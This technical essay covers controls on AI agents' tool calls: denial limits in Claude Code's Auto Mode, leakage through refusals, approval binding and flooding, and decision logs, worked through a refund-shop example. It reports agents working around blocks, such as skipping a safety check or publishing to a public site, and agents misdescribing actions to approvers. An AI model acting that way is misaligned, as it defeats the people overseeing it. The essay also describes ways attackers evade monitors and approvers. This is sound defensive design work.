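In Claude Code's Auto Mode, a model reviews the agent's commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops and asks a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends. The session limit catches an agent that mixes forbidden actions with harmless ones, which would keep resetting the count of consecutive denials. But the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's test, and at that rate 5,000 harmless actions would produce about 20 denials.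 A limit on total denials should therefore grow with the length of the session or cover only recent actions.

The shop should count rejections per customer and order, so that starting a new chat doesn't reset the limit. It shouldn't count temporary faults, or a short outage could lock out every agent.

The agent may also respond to a failure by trying a riskier action. Anthropic describes an agent that retried a failed deployment with an option that skipped the safety check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site. When Auto Mode denies an action, it instructs the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the block, but other ways to get the same result still need their own controls.

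### What a refusal reveals

A refusal gives the agent information, and whoever controls the agent can use it. Suppose an attacker's text leads an agent to request a protected file. The error reveals whether the file exists ("permission denied") or doesn't ("not found"), and the agent can then put that fact in an ordinary email. Chinaei calls this *causality laundering*. Systems that trace data from one tool to the next can miss it because the agent never received any data from the file.

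An attacker could use a series of refusals to work out which records exist and which rules protect them. Each refusal may reveal little, but ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities. Limits on rejections therefore reduce information leaks as well as wasted retries.

Chinaei's defence records every denied action in a graph of the session, alongside the allowed calls and the data they returned. It links each denial to the next tool call, because the monitor can't detect whether the denial influenced the model. The monitor can deny a linked call too. The graph also tracks which fields of a result came from untrusted sources.

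The monitor takes under a millisecond per decision, but it could block a lot of legitimate work, because a harmless call can follow a denial. If the monitor followed the pseudocode as printed, it would reject the corrected $120 refund because it comes right after the rejected $180 one. That second denial would then count against the next call, and so on, so a single mistake would block the rest of the session. The software may apply the rule more narrowly, since Chinaei expects it to miss attacks in which the agent makes several harmless calls before sending the information.

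His evidence is three hand-built scenarios, only one of which concerns leakage through denials. The graph blocked all three attacks, while a deliberately simple baseline missed them. He doesn't report a false-positive rate, the figure an operator would most need.

### Informative or generic messages

*KAIJU* (2026) instead withholds the reason for a block. The model plans all its tool calls in advance, the gate then checks them, and a blocked call returns only a generic error. The model can detect that the call failed, but the message doesn't identify which pattern triggered the block, so it also lacks the information the model would need to correct an unintentional mistake.

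The results in *MetaPermit* don't show what attackers could learn from refusals, because the test measured only whether they achieved their goal. No attack succeeded with full or generic messages, and two of 70 succeeded with silent denials.

The shop can decide how much to explain in each message. A reason may include facts the agent is already allowed to read for this customer and rules the shop would tell her anyway. The agent can read order 7731, so mentioning the $240 price and the $100 refund reveals nothing new. If the agent asks about another customer's order, it should get the same "order not available" reply as for an order that doesn't exist. A fraud check should also return a generic refusal, because an explanation would help someone adjust the next attempt. In each case, the full reason goes into a log for staff.

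### Holding an action for approval

When the agent proposes a $300 refund on an unrefunded $400 order, the gate holds the action because the amount exceeds the agent's $200 automatic limit. The gate stores the action's canonical form and requests a person's approval. If the person hasn't responded by a deadline, the gate rejects the refund.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) that an approval protects an action only if it covers exactly what will run and can't be produced by someone who controls the agent. European payment rules already require something similar for remote payments. The authorization code must be tied to the amount and recipient that the payer sees, and changing either invalidates the code.

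| Requirement | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The agent can't give the approval | It answers "yes" in the chat where the question appears |
| The approval names the exact action | The manager approves $300 and the agent submits $400 |
| Trusted code writes what the approver reads | The agent describes the $300 refund as $30 |
| The approval expires | The agent uses it after the customer has received a replacement |
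| The approval works once | The shop pays $300 twice |

In Kodathala and colleagues' system, a gateway outside the agent's reach converts the call to a canonical form and shows it on a card on the user's phone. The phone signs the digest. The gateway then executes the stored call and refuses any different arguments the agent submits.

A refund gate also has to rerun its checks after the manager approves, because the order may change while she is deciding. If something she saw has changed, such as whether the customer has opened a dispute, the refund should need her approval again.

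### What binding and a trusted card achieve

Kodathala and colleagues compared nine approval designs in 27,108 scripted trials. When approvals weren't tied to a specific action, attackers could always swap the arguments, reuse the approval or extend it to a new recipient, but none of these attacks succeeded against the full system. The researchers expected this result, because an approval that doesn't name the action can authorize a different one.

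Many developer tools lack this protection. Of the eight approval mechanisms the researchers could test for it, three resisted changes made after approval, one partly resisted them, and four did not. A product that uses one of those four could still be safe if its developers tie each approval to the approved action themselves.

Binding doesn't help if the approver agrees to the wrong action. In another test, the agent described a legitimate action while requesting an attacker's. A simulated approver who compared the description with the task let through 54% of these attacks when the agent wrote the description, and 3% with the trusted card. The card made no difference for a second simulated approver, who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on screen. Removing the explanation reduced the share of attacks this approver let through from 54% to 5%.

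Kodathala and colleagues then had 15 language models from nine vendors act as approvers for 23 attacks and 11 harmless actions that looked slightly suspicious. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. For example, all 15 approved an email when the agent's description omitted a hidden recipient, but refused it when the card listed that recipient.

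With the card, the models also refused 16% of the harmless actions, compared with none when they had the description. Most of these refusals occurred because the test materials replaced the text of some messages with a placeholder, which the models refused to send. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%. Even if every attack refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of the attacks with the card.

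The phone added no measurable protection over a trusted card on the agent's own computer, but the attacker could not control that computer's display in any of the experiments.

### People as approvers

That study had no human subjects, but Anthropic's August 2026 comparison of Auto Mode with manual approval did. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

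Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers worked in an environment where a mistake couldn't damage their own files. People may be more careful with their own money or data. Still, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts in real work. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, although many of those rejections may be about preferences rather than safety. A manager who sees five large refunds a day can review each one more carefully than a programmer who sees a hundred commands.

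In Anthropic's earlier test of an automated approver on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, the model missed 17%. It usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The model receives the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. Such a model shouldn't replace the person who approves refunds above the limit.

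### Approval flooding

An agent that can ask for approval repeatedly may eventually get it by mistake. Kodathala and colleagues limited each session to one pending request and six calls a minute, and locked the agent out after three denials. Flooding a modelled human with requests still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, down from 100% without the limits.

Repeated attempts work against a human approver as they do against a model judge. If decisions were independent, someone who misses 20% of bad requests would approve at least one of three about 49% of the time. For people who catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the figure is more than 99%. The shop could stop after a single denial by a person, since that person has already considered the case. It should also merge duplicate requests and apply the limit across sessions. Seven tools that Kodathala and colleagues tested for flooding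 had no limit within a run.

### The pressure to loosen the gate

Every needless prompt takes time and makes users less attentive to the next one, so they look for ways to stop the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules to allow certain commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost any program run.

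A more cautious method is to stop asking for approval of a type of action after enough approvals in a row. Taneja and Weber calculated how many are needed. If a fraction *ε* of actions is bad, the chance of *N* good ones in a row is (1 − *ε*)^*N*. For *N* = 10 and *ε* = 25.9%, this is 5%, so ten approvals in a row aren't enough to rule out, at 95% confidence, that a quarter of the actions are bad. Ruling out a rate above 5% requires 59 approvals in a row. If each rejection resets the count and the true rate is 5%, an operator would have to review 392 actions on average to reach 59 approvals in a row.

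Even 59 approvals are evidence only if the approver would have noticed a bad action, since someone who clicks "approve" on everything would also produce 59 approvals. The shop should therefore look for later problems, such as complaints and disputed payments, and have someone carefully recheck a sample of the approved actions.

Often the shop can correct a rule instead of removing it. If most held refunds are for returned goods that the warehouse has already received, the policy can automatically allow those up to $300 and keep the $200 limit for the rest. In *NOMOS*, one rule blocked tools until the customer had proved her identity, but the blocked tools included the two lookup tools needed to prove it. The repair exempted only those two. Its log entry records the rule's condition, the tools, the sentence in the written policy and the reason for the change.

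### What the decision log must contain

| Entry | How staff use it |
|---|---|
| Canonical form, digest and agent's identity | To establish who proposed what |
| Every check's verdict, with the rule and its version | To find the rule that blocks too much |
| The values the rule read, such as $240 and $100 | To repeat the decision after the order has changed |
| The message returned and the agent's next proposal | To find messages that lead to repeated mistakes |
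| The approver, the card she saw, her answer and how long she took | To detect approvals without reading |
| The result, including later complaints or corrections | To find bad actions that the gate allowed |

The log has to include allowed actions too, because reviewers who see only rejections can find rules that are too strict but not refunds that the gate should have stopped.

Each entry in Chinaei's log and in Taneja and Weber's includes a digest of the previous entry, so a later edit breaks the chain. This reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it. Taneja and Weber's records take up about 12 KB per check, so a shop with 10,000 actions a day would store 120 MB a day, or 44 GB a year. Storage on that scale is cheap, but their gate slowed from about 67 decisions a second to fewer than 20 as the first 15,000 records accumulated. The shop should therefore move old entries out of the database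 that the gate uses for its decisions. It also has to keep the agent from reading the log, because the log contains the reasons that the gate withheld.
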